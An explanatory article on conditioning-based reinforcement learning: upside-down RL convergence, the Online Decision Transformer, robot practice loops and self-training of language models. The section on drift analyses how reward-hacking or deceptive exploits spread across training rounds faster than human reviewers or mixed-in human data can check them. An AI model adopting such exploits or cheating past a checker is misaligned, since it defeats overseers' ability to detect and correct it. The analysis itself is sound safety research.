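In the earlier example with goals A and B, going left reaches A 60% of the time and going right reaches it 40% of the time. Suppose every run that misses A reaches B, and users request the two goals equally often. The conditioned model then reaches the requested goal 52% of the time. It still goes left in half of all runs, so the relabelled data looks the same as before, and further rounds leave the model at 52% instead of the 60% it could reach by always going left for A and right for B.

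If each direction instead led to its usual goal 99% of the time, the loop would settle at 98.02%, close to the best possible 99%. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the method converges to an optimal policy in a deterministic environment and behaves nearly optimally in a nearly deterministic one. For endless repetition, the proof of near-optimal behaviour needs extra conditions, such as there being only one optimal policy.

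Štrupl and colleagues also show that a tiny change to some random environments can abruptly change how often the agent reaches its goal. These problems carry over to online decision transformers, which they treat as a version of upside-down reinforcement learning with added randomness. Mixing some random play into each new policy let them drop the extra conditions. All of these proofs assume a finite environment and ignore errors from neural networks and limited data.

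### The Online Decision Transformer

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) applied the loop to the Decision Transformer. The model starts with ordinary training on a log. The program then stores the best logged trajectories in a memory, and as the model acts in the environment, each new trajectory replaces the oldest one. During this data collection, the program sets the target return to twice an expert's return. Before training on a new trajectory, it replaces that target with the return the model achieved.

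The loss still trains the model only to predict actions. To keep the model exploring, Zheng and colleagues made its actions random and set a minimum for their average entropy. A version without random actions became unstable.

Across eight locomotion datasets, 200,000 steps of online training raised the Online Decision Transformer's average score from 69.4 to 75.6. The same amount of online training raised the average score of IQL, a reward maximizer, from 74.0 to 74.7. More than half of the Online Decision Transformer's total gain came from one dataset for a hopping robot.

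Training on its own behaviour also changed how the model responded to requests. Before this training, requesting a higher return from the hopping robot produced a higher return, up to a request of about 0.85. Afterwards, returns stopped rising once the request reached about 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy. Users could then no longer get cautious or mediocre behaviour by requesting a low return, so one of the main differences between a conditioned model and a maximizer had largely disappeared.

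### Robots that learn from practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used a similar loop to train robots for household and factory work. Their model, π∗0.6, turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The robot attempts a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator can take over to correct mistakes.

A second network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, and the program uses its predictions to estimate each action's advantage. Actions above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The program always labels human corrections positive. The model learns to predict both kinds of action, and developers request the positive kind when the robot is running.

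The practised version completed more than twice as many tasks per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry as the same model trained only on earlier data and demonstrations. It failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove a mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Training on the robot's own attempts can therefore change its behaviour quickly when the success label singles out one behaviour. The robot might learn a shortcut just as quickly if the label rewarded it.

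Each round of training restarts from the original pretrained model and uses all the data collected so far, including the human demonstrations. Both choices keep the system closer to its starting point, and the researchers found restarting useful for avoiding drift. But the newer data still comes from the improved policies, so restarting does not undo the change in the training data.

Other robotics groups have adopted this approach. *WCM* (2026) uses it on a real robot arm because methods that need constant new attempts risk damaging the hardware. *GigaBrain-0.5M∗* (2026) describes conditioning on value estimates as a way to avoid policy gradients, which are unstable and need a lot of data when the models are large. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that collecting data in batches also lets developers test each new policy before the next round.

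### Language models that learn from their own answers

Language-model developers use the same loop when they have a model write many answers, keep the good ones and train the model on them. Russo cites STaR, a 2022 method that trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. He also cites work on Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used such a loop to stabilize reinforcement learning.

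Luck in the environment cannot mislead a model that is writing text, but the check on its answer can still be wrong. If the checking program accepts a correct answer reached by cheating, the next model learns from the cheating too.

### Would anyone notice the drift?

In 2022, Marks proposed an online loop to improve on human performance without losing the safety advantages of imitation. The model would start from human demonstrations, add its own runs to the data, and aim for a high percentile of the scores so far, such as the 95th. Marks expected new behaviour to spread slowly, because the model would at first give it low probability. People would have time to notice deception or reward hacking and give negative feedback. Marks also suggested keeping a fixed share of human data, perhaps half.

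How fast a behaviour spreads depends on how much it improves the score. The table shows two exploits that each start in 1% of runs. The modest exploit succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 50% for honest runs. The strong exploit comes from the earlier log, where 90% of exploits and 2% of honest runs reached the top score. In the columns with half human data, the model trains on equal numbers of original runs and its own runs in every round after the first.

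| Rounds | Modest exploit | Modest exploit, half human data | Strong exploit | Strong exploit, half human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 7% | 4% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 7 | 55% | 7% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The modest exploit fits Marks's prediction. A reviewer who read 20 runs after each round would have a 93% chance of reading at least one that contains the exploit by the third round, when it appears in only 7% of runs, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it. With half human data, the modest exploit levels off at about 13% of runs, but the strong exploit spreads too fast for the human data to help. Using half human data halves the factor by which a rare behaviour grows each round, so a behaviour that succeeds more than twice as often as the alternative can still take over.

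Aiming for a moving percentile also lets later rounds change the model's behaviour as much as earlier ones. If the definition of success is fixed, success becomes more common as the model improves, so each round can change behaviour less. A request for the top 5% can make an action up to 20 times as likely in every round, as long as scores still vary, or up to 3.2 million times as likely after five rounds.

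Marks recognized that a model trained on its own behaviour for long enough could come to treat reward hacking or deception as normal and high-scoring. One proposed test was whether the model would discover a bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points, and how fast the exploit would spread. Researchers do not appear to have published that test, or any comparison of this training loop with a reward maximizer on a deliberately flawed reward. Zheng and colleagues found that a moving percentile target for performance did worse than a fixed high target.

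Alignment researchers have had a related debate about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high ratings from people or from a model that predicts their ratings. The alternative is to condition the language model on the ratings, as Korbak and colleagues did with automatic scores.

Supporters of conditioning argue that RLHF pushes a model towards whatever gets the highest rating, including answers that exploit the raters' mistakes. A conditioned model can instead aim for a rating that good human answers regularly receive. It also keeps more of the variety in human writing, which helps when a user wants several different suggestions. But predicting the full range of human answers is harder than finding one that scores well, so conditioned models tend to perform worse.

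This advantage shrinks as the requested rating rises. Some people who prefer conditioning still think the danger lies in the highest-scoring policies themselves, whether they come from RLHF or repeated conditioning. The convergence theorem supports this view, since with exact predictions and enough rounds, repeated conditioning reaches an optimal policy for the same success label. RLHF also has a practical advantage, because it needs people who can judge an answer, while Marks's scheme needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, even if they do it badly.

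### The cost of staying near the data

Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, measured how much performance developers may lose by using the supervised loop. They trained decision transformers on logs, then continued training them online with either the Online Decision Transformer's loss or reward maximization alone. One maximizer used PPO, and the other used GRPO, which compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. The table gives average scores.

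| Starting data | Before online training | Online Decision Transformer | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements of walking and hopping robots | 12.7 | 20.1 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Mediocre movements of the same robots | 59.9 | 85.1 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Robot hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Ant robot in a maze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

The supervised loop fell furthest behind the maximizers when the log was poor, because it can only produce more of the successes it already has, and random movements contain few. Luo and Zhu also cite Yan and colleagues' explanation that the supervised loss trains the model on how its actions should change with the requested return, while improving requires knowing how the return changes with the actions.

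The maximizers needed several to tens of times as many environment steps but made far fewer network updates, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal numbers of either. They also had to stop relabelling trajectories with the achieved return, because PPO and GRPO compare an action's probability under the new and old policies, and that comparison isn't valid if the requested return changes after the model has acted.

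The result was the opposite on real robots. When Amin and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on the same batch of data as π∗0.6, they had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable, and the policy completed far fewer laundry tasks per hour than π∗0.6. PPO works best with fresh attempts from the current policy, which are easy to collect in a simulator but slow and expensive to collect on a robot. The robotics groups chose conditioning for these practical reasons, so they will have less reason to use it if fresh attempts become easier to collect.
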